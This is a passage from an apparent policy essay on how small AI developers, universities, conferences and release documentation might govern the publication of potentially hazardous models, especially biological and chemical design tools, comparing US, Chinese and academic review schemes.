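| 3: designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

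The developer chooses the level, preferably with a biosecurity expert. Many developers have no access to one, so Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. The developer considers how far its tool could make each scenario possible, then looks for three features that might justify a higher level: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that work across many organisms. A small team could manage something close to this triage by itself.

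Checking users is harder. At level 2, the developer may only confirm an email address and an affiliation. At level 3, it might hold a video call with the applicant and look up their publications, and at level 4 it would also verify the project. Carter and Butchello say even the simplest checks could be difficult to maintain where resources are short or staff turnover is high. They ask funders to provide cheap or free hosting, and they favour shared platforms that would check users on behalf of many developers. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access of this kind for its own collection of data and tools.

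Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also focus on users in *Know Your Scientist*, which proposes a three-tier scheme inspired by the identity checks banks use against money laundering. They argue that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is poorly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. But checks on people tend to favour those at well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello worry particularly about researchers in poorer countries. An independent programmer with no publications could have similar trouble, even with a legitimate project.

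### The protein designers' promises

Protein designers have tried a voluntary version of such duties. After a summit at the University of Washington in October 2023, they drew up *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which had 186 signatories by April 2025. The signatories are mostly senior researchers, and according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, a signature does not imply endorsement by the researcher's institution.

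Among other things, they promise to evaluate their software continuously, report research that raises concerns, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards. The DNA promise suits small teams especially well because a designed protein cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and choosing a supplier that screens orders requires no expertise in testing models.

The statement suggests testing models before release as one way to keep a more general promise, although *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, describes the signatories as committed to evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before release. Signatories can carry out each promise in the way that suits them, and no outside body decides whether they have done enough.

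Under the statement, protein designers would share a model unless they had identified a meaningful risk that they could not resolve, whereas Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks were under control. If a small team has not tested its model, the statement's rule would usually favour publishing it, while the other rule would favour waiting. Triage is a workable compromise. A team would publish by default, but if one of its triage answers raised concern, it would first need evidence that the risks were under control.

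### Can a small team measure the danger?

A capability-based duty is of little use if the developer cannot tell what its model can do. The EU chapter expects evaluators to have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or similar qualifications, and to have enough time and computing power. Few small teams have evaluators like this, and a poorly done test might make a dangerous model look safe.

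Supporters offer two solutions: shared tests and reliance on the original model's results. Shared tests would help with cyberattack and general scientific ability, where developers can automate much of the work. But detailed tests for biological weapons could give useful ideas to people who want to build them. The protein designers warn in their statement against creating "roadmaps for misuse", so a trusted institute may have to keep some tests private and run them for small developers.

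Relying on the original results works well for the legal model, because the students have not tried to add any dangerous ability, but not for the virology model, where the change itself could add one. So this solution mainly spares harmless projects unnecessary work. For the few projects that triage flags, a duty to consult a qualified evaluator makes more sense than a duty to do the evaluation alone.

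### Is there any added risk to regulate?

Critics can also argue that most small releases add almost nothing to what people could already do. This is probably true of a compressed copy of a popular model. In such cases, triage ends after comparing the copy with models people can already download. Comparing it with a fixed reference model is better than comparing it with the most recent release, because a long series of small increases would eventually show up.

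AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a broader version of the argument, maintaining that even the best models gave malicious users only "negligible advantages" and that there was little evidence of open models materially increasing catastrophic risk. That judgement concerned the models of August 2025, and models have become much more capable since. The article's demand for evidence before restrictions is still reasonable, but for open weights the evidence has to come from tests before release, because a released model cannot be withdrawn if it proves harmful.

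### Would caution give large companies more power?

The AI Frontiers article is most persuasive on who would lose from restrictions. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor and block users, so it can comply with safety rules more easily than one that publishes weights. If the rules keep open models well behind the best closed ones, everyone else will depend on a few firms for the most capable AI. The article counts more than 160,000 models that developers had made from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, a rough indication of how many people build on open weights. It also warns of a regulatory cliff, where a developer who crosses a threshold faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply.

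A staged duty would avoid some of this. Nearly all of those modified models would need only triage, and a developer whose model was flagged would know what to do next. The article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision to release a model. Its main objection is to rules that forbid publication on weak evidence.

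The concern about power is more serious for general models than for specialised biological tools, since few people need a level 4 tool and many of those who do could still use one through an API. For most small developers, the greatest danger comes from the rules for the companies whose models they modify. If Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing strong models because the duties were too heavy or too vague, the four students would lose their starting point, even if their own obligations were light.

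## The case for review by the university

If four doctoral students have to consult somebody before they publish a risky model, their university is the obvious choice. Research universities already have committees that review experiments involving people, animals or hazardous organisms. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from the main American funder of medical research, calls these committees the three pillars of institutional oversight. People who favour university review would add AI to this system instead of building a new one.

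### What a university can offer

Unlike a small laboratory, a university employs lawyers, security staff and specialists in many fields. It also has authority over its researchers, so it can tell a group to delay a release without first settling whether the group counts as a "developer" under a statute. It handles the grant money, which gives researchers a strong reason to answer its questions. METR's template for less advanced developers has a blank for a reviewing committee, and a university could fill it in on behalf of all its laboratories.

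Sharing a committee also spreads the work of review. If triage flagged nine of a university's projects in a year and five reviewers each spent six hours on every flagged project, the reviews would take 270 hours. That is less than a fifth of one full-time job, not counting any testing of the flagged models.

How well university review would work depends on which existing committee the university copies, because these committees differ greatly in what they examine and what they can require.

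### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Dual-use research is research meant for good ends whose results could also do serious harm. American review of it goes back to the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report found that nobody was responsible for deciding, before an experiment began, whether the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should require such a decision, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily.

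Fink's committee preferred to use existing biosafety committees, which about 400 institutions had registered with NIH, mostly to check genetic engineering. Under the proposal, researchers would state on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The biosafety committee would clear the project or refer it to a national committee, and the hardest cases could go to the director of NIH. The report recommended leaving decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

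The U.S. government issued dual-use policies in 2012 and 2014 and a framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2017. It merged them into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which put computational models under voluntary guidance only. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, and President Trump ordered a replacement that month.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. Most of the outcomes resemble those on Fink's list, but Fink's committee only wanted such experiments reviewed, whereas the government now refuses to fund them.

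The policy still permits funding for "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, after a review:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist decides whether the project might meet either definition and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist works with the university's "institutional review entity" on a first analysis of risks and benefits. The entity has at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee.
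3. A designated university official certifies the application, under penalty of law.
4. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the entity write a full assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous results. A single independent federal body reviews both, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation to the agency. Its members include specialists in microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement.
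5. After an award, the entity checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The university's reviewers therefore assess and monitor the work, while the funding agency decides. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One scientist's violation can also count as the university's. Each year, the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is harmless, to catch any that are wrong.

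The policy is inconsistent about which universities need a review entity. One passage applies the requirement to institutions whose federally funded research has gain-of-function potential, and another applies it to every institution with federal life sciences funding. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, takes the broader reading. Under that reading, a small college with one biology grant would need to form a five-member committee even if its research has no gain-of-function potential.

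Most AI projects fall outside these requirements. Purely computational research, including building models and designing new biological agents on a computer, "is not prohibited" unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to use such work to create or modify a dangerous agent. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

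The students with the virology model could therefore probably publish it without showing any committee their plans. The neighbouring laboratory would need a review to carry out a risky experiment that the model had suggested, but a stranger who downloaded the model and had no federal grant would not.

Universities were still waiting for detailed instructions in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, or until 17 November if counted from the policy's date. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until its own requirements exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advises institutions to watch for the guidance. A delay would not be unusual, since Reason (2025) reported that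 earlier deadlines under the same presidential order passed without a new policy.

### What scientists dislike about the wording

The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but calls the difference between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous and points out that the penalty for a violation is high (ASM, 2026). This combination is a problem because scientists have to decide which label applies before starting the work, and one means a ban while the other means a review.

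The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the new policy too permissively or too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intends to discourage all kinds of research connected with infectious disease.

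Experience under the 2025 order, whose wording the policy largely keeps, gives these worries some support. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, 40 projects that NIH paused that year remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others study antibodies and do not use pathogens directly.

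The same article reports the government's best argument for the new federal body, which is NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's point that agencies should not grade their own work. A university that reviews its own researchers has a similar conflict of interest. Still, another layer of review has to catch something the existing layers miss. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap the new committee fills. For published AI models the gap is fairly clear, because most universities have no committee responsible for reviewing them.

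Gronvall also objects that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce. This is less of a problem for AI, because a university can test a finished model before anyone uploads it. Fink's committee wanted early review because biologists discuss results with colleagues long before they submit a paper, but a model's weights are easier to keep private until release. A sensible AI review would therefore have two stages, a quick check when the group chooses its training data and a second review when it has a model to test.

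### Ethics boards for research on people

Ethics boards protect people who take part in research. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, and most follow a federal regulation known as the Common Rule.

The researcher submits a plan for the study, usually with the consent form that participants will see. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The members ask whether the study exposes participants to unnecessary risk, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risk, and whether people can make an informed choice about taking part. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and it can suspend a study already under way. It has more power than the new life sciences entities, which mainly prepare cases for others to decide.

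But the board reviews only research involving living people with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. It would probably not review the work of the students who train a model on published court judgments, even though the judgments name real people, because the information is already public.

Under the Common Rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they weigh. This limit is sensible, because without it a board could block a study of welfare payments because its members disliked the policies that might follow. But most of the possible harm from a published model lies in those later effects. A pensioner defrauded by a criminal using the model was never a participant in the research, and the board had no duty to consider that person. A university that wants these harms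 reviewed needs a separate committee or mandate.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created a committee, the Ethics and Society Review, to examine harm to society. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues designed the review and introduced it in 2020 with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which gives grants to Stanford researchers. It handled 41 proposals in its first year.

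Researchers who apply for a grant attach a short statement describing how the project could harm society or particular groups, and how they will change the design to reduce the danger. The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit, as it would anyway, and passes the promising ones to a panel of faculty members from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science. The panellists read the statement with the proposal and may send back questions, suggest further safeguards or ask for a conversation. The institute releases the money only after the team has completed this process.

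The panel has no general authority over laboratories, but it has influence because it speaks to researchers when they want funding and can still easily change the design. It also has no fixed list of forbidden results, so researchers don't have to work out whether their project is "dangerous" or only "potentially" dangerous. The disadvantage is that two panels could reach different conclusions about the same project, and a confident applicant might talk a panel out of its concerns.

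The burden on a small group is light. The legal students could write their statement in an afternoon, perhaps promising to test whether the model invents precedents. The virology students would have a harder time, but the panel could put them in touch with a biosecurity specialist before they collected any data.

### China's ethics committees

China has gone further by making ethics committees a national requirement. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics review, which took effect that December. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up a committee if they work in areas such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and their research touches on ethically sensitive questions.

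The lead researcher applies to the committee by describing the project, its risks and a plan for controlling them. The committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. For work with data and algorithms, it considers matters such as privacy, fairness, transparency, reliability and whether people can keep the system under control. It can approve the project, require changes or reject it. It monitors approved projects and can suspend or end them.

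Unlike an American ethics board, the committee can consider projects without human participants if they might endanger health, the environment or public order. A few kinds of AI work also need a second review by outside experts. These include systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published more specific draft measures for AI. The draft provided for service centres that could carry out reviews, train staff and advise institutions. These centres would help small organisations most.

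The Chinese rules cover much more than Stanford's programme because the duty to seek review does not depend on a particular grant. But "public order" can include political speech as well as physical danger, so a university in another country that copied the rules would need a narrower definition of harm to protect academic freedom.

### A chemistry model before the committees

Suppose six people in a university chemistry department have fine-tuned an open-weight model on published reactions so that it can plan how to make new pesticides, and they want to publish the weights. Some pesticides belong to the same chemical family as nerve agents, so the model might also help someone make a weapon. Twelve chemists from other universities have agreed to rate the model's answers.

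A life sciences review entity would probably never see the project. The July 2026 policy defines biological agents as microbes, other infectious material and toxins of biological origin, which leaves out synthetic chemicals, and the work is purely computational. The group could ask the entity for advice voluntarily, and its members would be used to considering whether information could help someone cause serious harm. But they need expertise only in the life sciences, so perhaps none of them could recognise a route to a nerve agent.

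The ethics board would check that the twelve chemists had agreed freely to take part and that the group stored their answers safely, and it might well decide that the study was exempt from full review. It would not consider the risk that someone might use the model to poison people. If the group wrote "ethics approval obtained" on the model card, readers could also wrongly assume that somebody had checked whether the model was safe to publish.

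Stanford's panel would come closest to addressing the real problem, if the group had applied for a grant that the panel covers. The group's statement would have to address misuse, and the panel could press for safeguards such as leaving data on highly toxic compounds out of training, having a chemical weapons specialist test the model, and keeping the weights private if the tests went badly. However, the panel would be reading a proposal for a model that did not yet exist. If the group decided to publish the weights two years later, after spending the grant, the panel could do little to stop it. The panel would also know nothing about a model that the group trained without a grant on spare departmental computers.

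A Chinese university's committee could consider the danger to health and forbid the release, no matter who funded the work. Pesticide planning does not clearly fall into any of the AI categories that need a second expert review, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the first committee included a suitable chemist.

For this group, the best arrangement would combine the life sciences question about serious misuse, the ethics board's power to stop a project and Stanford's practice of discussing safeguards with the researchers. It should apply to model releases as well as grant applications. A screening question about toxic chemicals would flag the pesticide model, while a model that predicts the colour of dyes could proceed without further review.

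### Do universities have the expertise and the time?

The most serious practical objection is that few universities have people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But universities do have specialists in most of the hazardous fields. A committee could ask a toxicologist to examine the pesticide model's answers, and that toxicologist might notice a problem that six synthetic chemists had overlooked. The committee would still need outside help for a thorough test.

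Speed matters too. The federal life sciences body may take 90 days, which is tolerable for a five-year laboratory project, but an AI group may train a model in a week and would miss its conference deadline waiting for an answer. Long delays would also tempt students to upload a model from a personal account. A committee could reduce delays by clearing ordinary projects automatically and promising a first answer on flagged ones within, say, ten working days.

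A university's own interests can also bias its reviews. A committee may go easy on a professor who brings in large grants and be harsh with a student whose project could embarrass the university. Including members from outside the university and allowing appeals help with both problems. Whether researchers change their plans after such a review is an empirical question, and a committee that only collects forms would waste everyone's time.

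The link to funding is also weaker in AI than in biology. A biologist who loses federal money may have to close the laboratory, whereas a student can fine-tune a small model on a borrowed graphics card. A funding condition would also have to cover all work at the university, or it would miss work that a company pays for. The July 2026 policy is a partial precedent for this broader coverage, since it requires universities with federal life sciences money to report risky biological research funded by others.

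### Developers without a university

A hobbyist who modifies models at home has no committee, dean or grant officer. The American life sciences policy counts even a one-person business as a "research institution", but its binding duties apply only to those who seek or receive federal money. It strongly encourages others to follow similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect later eligibility for funding, but a volunteer who never expects a grant can ignore both.

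A shared board is the usual suggestion. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan for controlling pathogen data allows a regional committee to do the work of an institutional one. China's 2023 measures require people who belong to no institution to entrust their review, in writing, to a qualified committee. American ethics boards can also review studies for other institutions, and some independent boards do so for a fee. A small college could use a similar arrangement for AI, but an unpaid maintainer is unlikely to pay hundreds of dollars for a review of software they release for free.

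A volunteer board would suit maintainers better. In 2013 the amateur biology network DIYbio.org opened an online service where biosafety professionals answered hobbyists' questions without charge. An open-source foundation or a group of universities could run something similar for AI, with a short form and a list of specialists willing to look at a flagged model. The service could also advise maintainers of agent tools on their default settings.

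Such a board would mostly help people who are already careful. A volunteer who removes a model's refusals on principle is unlikely to ask for permission, and the board could not impose a delay. Its members would need legal protection in case they cleared a model that later did harm. They would also need a way to keep submissions confidential, since a file of unpublished dangerous models would attract thieves. They could start with the descriptions and test results, and ask for the weights only when they had a secure place to keep them.

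## The case for professional norms: conference rules and release checklists

People who favour professional norms would build on existing habits. A doctoral student who wants to publish at a leading conference has to answer the organisers' questions, and a maintainer who would never write to an advisory board may still fill in a form when uploading a model if other maintainers do the same. Supporters argue that peers can influence students and hobbyists whom no law or committee reaches, that the work takes hours instead of months, and that organisers can revise the rules every year.

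Norms for papers have more force than norms for releases, because a conference can refuse a paper and students need publications to get jobs. Model cards, release checklists, licences and project badges go with the model, dataset or software, and a developer who leaves them out usually loses nothing unless the host requires them. But hobbyists rarely submit papers, so release documents matter more for them.

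### What conferences require of authors

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Natural language processing researchers use the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which share a peer-review system, ACL Rolling Review. People who study attacks on computer systems, including AI systems, often publish at USENIX Security.

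| Conference | What authors provide | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact | No checklist; in extreme cases, ethical problems |
| ICML 2026 | A statement of broader impact, which can be a stock sentence | In extreme cases, ethical problems |
| ICLR 2027 | A promise to follow the ethics code; an ethics statement is optional | A breach of the code, at any point |
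| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist, with a section number or a reason for each answer | Systematic failure to answer |
| USENIX Security 2027 | An ethics appendix, strongly encouraged but optional | Ethical problems, at the committee's discretion |

NeurIPS (2026) and ICML handle papers that raise ethical concerns in much the same way. An ordinary reviewer, or the area chair who supervises the reviewers, flags the paper, and ethics reviewers then write comments. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject it on ethical grounds, and they can do so however good the science is. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and says that authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

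NeurIPS needs few ethics reviewers because most papers are never flagged for ethics review. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, so if reviewers flagged 1% of 20,000 submissions and each flagged paper needed two ethics reviews, 80 volunteers could do the work. But the system depends on the first reviewer to flag hazards, and that reviewer is usually a technical specialist who may not recognise them.

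The NeurIPS ethics code covers some of the same dangers as a frontier safety framework. Under the code, authors should consider whether somebody could use their work to injure or kill people, and the conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards that allow controlled use, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. The students with the virology model could satisfy that with a tick box, which is much weaker than the checks on users that Carter and Butchello propose for hazardous biological tools.

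ICML's *Research Ethics* limits the duty to risks directly connected with the work. Authors don't have to fully address speculative uses of a general-purpose method. This seems right for most student projects, including the legal model. The categories for flagging a paper are less helpful because they include none for biological or chemical hazards. They cover fairness, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance and research integrity. A reviewer worried about the virology model would probably choose "inappropriate applications", and the conference might then assign an expert in human rights instead of biosecurity.

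Ordinary reviewers can also act on ethical problems. ICML's review form lists unaddressed ethical considerations among the reasons for giving a paper the lowest of six scores. A student's paper is far more likely to be kept out of the conference by a low score than by a formal rejection on ethical grounds.

ICLR lets authors decide whether their paper raises a problem that calls for an ethics statement. This saves time, but authors who have overlooked a danger will see no reason to write a statement.

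### How the rules developed

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues argued that researchers in their field routinely described the benefits of their work and left out the harms, and that peer reviewers should expect papers to cover both. NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Many authors, particularly theorists, did not know what to write.

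The NeurIPS 2021 organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. They wanted to give authors more structure without much extra work, and to treat social impact alongside ordinary matters of good research, such as limitations and reproducibility. Authors could answer "no" to a question and still have their paper accepted. NeurIPS still expects them to consider negative effects, but they may discuss these anywhere in the paper. A later version added a question that suits small developers well, asking what safeguards accompany the release of a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse.

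A committee drafted the NeurIPS ethics code in 2022, and authors have had to follow it since 2023. The code gave reviewers a written standard for deciding which papers to flag. NeurIPS now rejects papers without the checklist before review.

Other conferences have borrowed heavily from these documents. ACL Rolling Review based most of its checklist on the 2021 NeurIPS version, and ICML adapted its ethics guidelines from the NeurIPS code. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), written for a European machine learning conference, is inspired by ICLR's code. This borrowing helps small groups because they meet familiar questions wherever they submit. It also spreads the documents' gaps, such as the lack of a separate category for biological or chemical hazards.

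Security research had a different history. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system kernel without their consent. Their paper, accepted by a leading security conference in 2021, caused a public controversy. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, and nine mentioned the Minnesota paper when explaining why ethics had become more prominent. Two of the top four security conferences set up ethics committees in 2022.

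USENIX Security went furthest. In 2025 it required an ethics section in every paper, even on subjects like cryptography where authors had rarely written one. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page. Authors had to identify everyone the research could affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and explain why they had decided to do the research and publish it. They also had to confirm that their plans for after publication were ethical.

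For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional again. In its preliminary call, USENIX expects established methods to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper. People who favour capability-based duties want a similar triage for models.

These changes support the claim that organisers can revise norms quickly. In a smaller example, ICML added the EU AI Act to its category for legal problems between 2024 and 2025. However, organisers don't have to revise their norms. ICLR promised to review its ethics code regularly, at first every year, but the code still gives August 2020 as the date of its last review. Frequent revision also causes problems. Half of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the guidelines kept changing, and a group without an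 experienced senior member will find it hardest to keep up.

### Review often comes after release

NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and USENIX Security all let authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before the conference has decided on it. NeurIPS explains that this lets authors establish the date of their work and share it promptly. Few students would agree to wait for a decision in a field where several groups may have the same idea within weeks.

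Many groups publish a model's weights when they submit the paper. For ICML 2026, authors submitted by 28 January and heard the result on 30 April, 92 days later. For ICLR 2027, the wait is 84 days. If the virology students upload everything on the day they submit, anyone can download the model for about three months before the program chairs decide, and rejecting the paper will not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

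A paper can be as hard to withdraw as a released model. ICLR keeps papers public and unaltered even if their authors withdraw them after the deadline, so students who realised during review that they had included dangerous instructions would be unable to remove them. Some security conferences have published disputed papers with a statement about the ethical concerns on the first page, but one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the copies on preprint servers often lack it. Another interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it.

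Conference rules also encourage release. NeurIPS asks authors to make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine them, and USENIX makes acceptance conditional on publishing any materials that can be made public. Both conferences allow for caution, and USENIX accepts the risk of misuse by attackers as a reason to withhold materials. Still, a group has to justify keeping a pesticide-planning model private, when publishing it would satisfy the openness rule.

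A conference rule can influence authors before submission if they know about it early enough. Security researchers who find a software flaw normally warn the software's owner before they tell the public. For its 2026 conference, USENIX expected researchers to give this warning as soon as they found the flaw, and it could reject papers whose authors had waited without a convincing reason. An equivalent rule for AI might require authors to test a hazardous model before uploading it and to report both dates. Reviewers could check that the test came first, and a student planning a paper would know about the requirement months ahead.

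Offering advice is less reliable. One security conference let researchers bring ethical questions to it in advance, but two senior interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that it closed the service because few people used it. One reason was that the researchers who wrote the most troubling papers often had not noticed an ethical problem.

### Documents that accompany a release

A small developer can choose from several lightweight instruments for documenting a model, dataset or tool:

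- **Model cards.** Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2018. The developer describes the model, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data, the test results for different groups of people, and any ethical concerns.
- **Datasheets for datasets.** Gebru and colleagues proposed these in the same year. They contain questions about why and how somebody collected the data, what it contains, what people should not use it for and who maintains it.
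- **The ACL checklist.** Authors answer it when submitting a paper, but much of it concerns the data, code and models they publish.
- **The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet.** A group of open-model developers and researchers published this guide in 2024. It lists more than 250 tools and other resources, from choosing data to monitoring use, and is closer to a reading list than a form.
- **The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance.** The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Its 2023 guidance varies with how capable a model is and how the developer will release it.
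- **Responsible AI licences.** These let anyone use a model except for listed purposes, such as harming children or spreading falsehoods in order to hurt people. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must pass on the same restrictions.
- **The OpenSSF Best Practices badge.** The Open Source Security Foundation awards it to software projects whose maintainers answer more than 60 questions about how they run the project. It is the only one of the seven instruments designed for software projects, and so for most maintainers of agent tools.

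| Instrument | Misuse | Dangerous capability | Testing | Contact for reports | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Yes | No | Yes, mainly performance | Yes | No |
| Datasheet | Partly: unsuitable uses | No | No | Yes | Partly: fate of old versions |
| ACL checklist | Yes | No | Yes, mainly performance | No | No |
| Cheatsheet | Yes | Partly: tools for assessing risks | Yes | Partly: through model cards | No |
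| Partnership on AI guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, internal and external | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible AI licence | Yes, by prohibition | No | No | No | Partly: limits on users who break the terms |
| OpenSSF badge | No | No | Yes, for software faults | Yes | No |

The ACL checklist has the most useful wording on misuse for a beginner. Authors consider what happens when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results in its intended use, and when somebody misuses it. The legal students might write that the model drafts summaries well, that it sometimes invents a precedent, and that a fraudster could use it to write convincing legal threats. The checklist also suggests remedies, including restricted release. A licence lets a developer forbid misuse without having to predict it, but a volunteer is unlikely to sue over a breach and criminals will ignore the terms.

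*Dangerous capability.* A developer could complete a model card, a datasheet and the ACL checklist without ever considering whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers. A careful developer would mention such a danger under risks, but the virology students need a question that prompts them to consult a specialist, and none of these forms includes one. The Partnership on AI's guidance deals with dangerous capabilities most directly, but much of it is written for companies with evaluators and a risk team.

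The tests reported on a typical model card measure how well a model does its job. The legal students could report excellent results without knowing whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. For software, the OpenSSF badge calls for automated tests and a tool that scans the code for common mistakes. A maintainer could meet these requirements with an agent that deletes files without asking, because the program would be doing what its author intended.

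*Contact for reports.* To earn the badge, software maintainers must publish instructions for reporting a security flaw and answer reports within 14 days. A model card normally includes an address for questions, but the developer need not reply. Adding the 14-day promise to the card would take a small team very little work.

Model and dataset documentation is little help once a release turns out to be harmful. A datasheet covers what will happen to old versions, and the Partnership on AI recommends a policy for retiring models. Under the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, users had to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Once the weights are public, the developer can at most remove the download, explain why and tell known users.

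### Framework elements that none of these instruments covers

The most important omissions from the seven instruments are capability thresholds and conditions for halting, which large companies have adopted in their frameworks. None sets in advance a test result at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The virology students could discover that their model gives novices real help with a dangerous virus, record this accurately and publish anyway. The Partnership on AI comes closest, since it advises developers of the most advanced models to start with restricted access.

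Whistleblower protection is also missing. A student may disagree with a supervisor who wants to publish a risky model, but a model card gives the student no way to object. NeurIPS has an address for reporting breaches of its code, but the student could use it only once there was a paper to report. The 2026 USENIX guidelines came a little closer, since teams are expected to consider the power of senior members over junior ones, but only as part of protecting researchers' wellbeing.

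Only the Partnership on AI's guidance includes some elements, such as outside assessment of a model's safety and the prevention of leaks. Leaks matter less to most small developers, who plan to publish the weights anyway. But a group that decides a model is too dangerous to release will need to store it securely, which model cards don't cover.

### Boilerplate and the written record

The main objection to professional norms is that developers assess themselves, so they can write something bland and carry on. ICML even offers authors a stock statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is reasonable for a paper on faster matrix multiplication, but the virology students could use the same statement.

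Strict enforcement can make the problem worse. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. A senior interviewee compared this with complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse one password. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common the practice is, but a student with a deadline has an obvious reason to do it.

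Supporters reply that even a lazy answer creates a record. Without a form, the virology students could later say that nobody raised the question of misuse. If they had written that their model posed no particular risk, a reviewer or journalist could quote the claim and ask what they based it on. ICML warns authors that the stock sentence will be visible if somebody later flags the paper. In 2026, ICML also began publishing each accepted paper's original submission and reviews, partly "to improve accountability". At ICLR, anyone with an account can publicly challenge a paper for two weeks during review.

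The record is less complete at NeurIPS, where authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This encourages frank discussion, but it also lets authors hide the most informative criticism. For model releases, nobody has the job of reading hundreds of thousands of model cards, so for most small projects a false statement will be discovered only if something goes wrong.

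Better questions would help more than stricter penalties. Developers can easily answer "Did you discuss potential risks?" with a vague paragraph, but it is harder to be vague when asked which dangerous abilities they tested, how and when. "Not tested" should be an acceptable answer, because otherwise developers without the means to test have a reason to lie. ACL Rolling Review already accepts a "no" with an explanation, and NeurIPS and ICML instruct reviewers not to penalize authors for being open about harms. A host or user who sees "not tested" on a virology model can decide to be careful with it.

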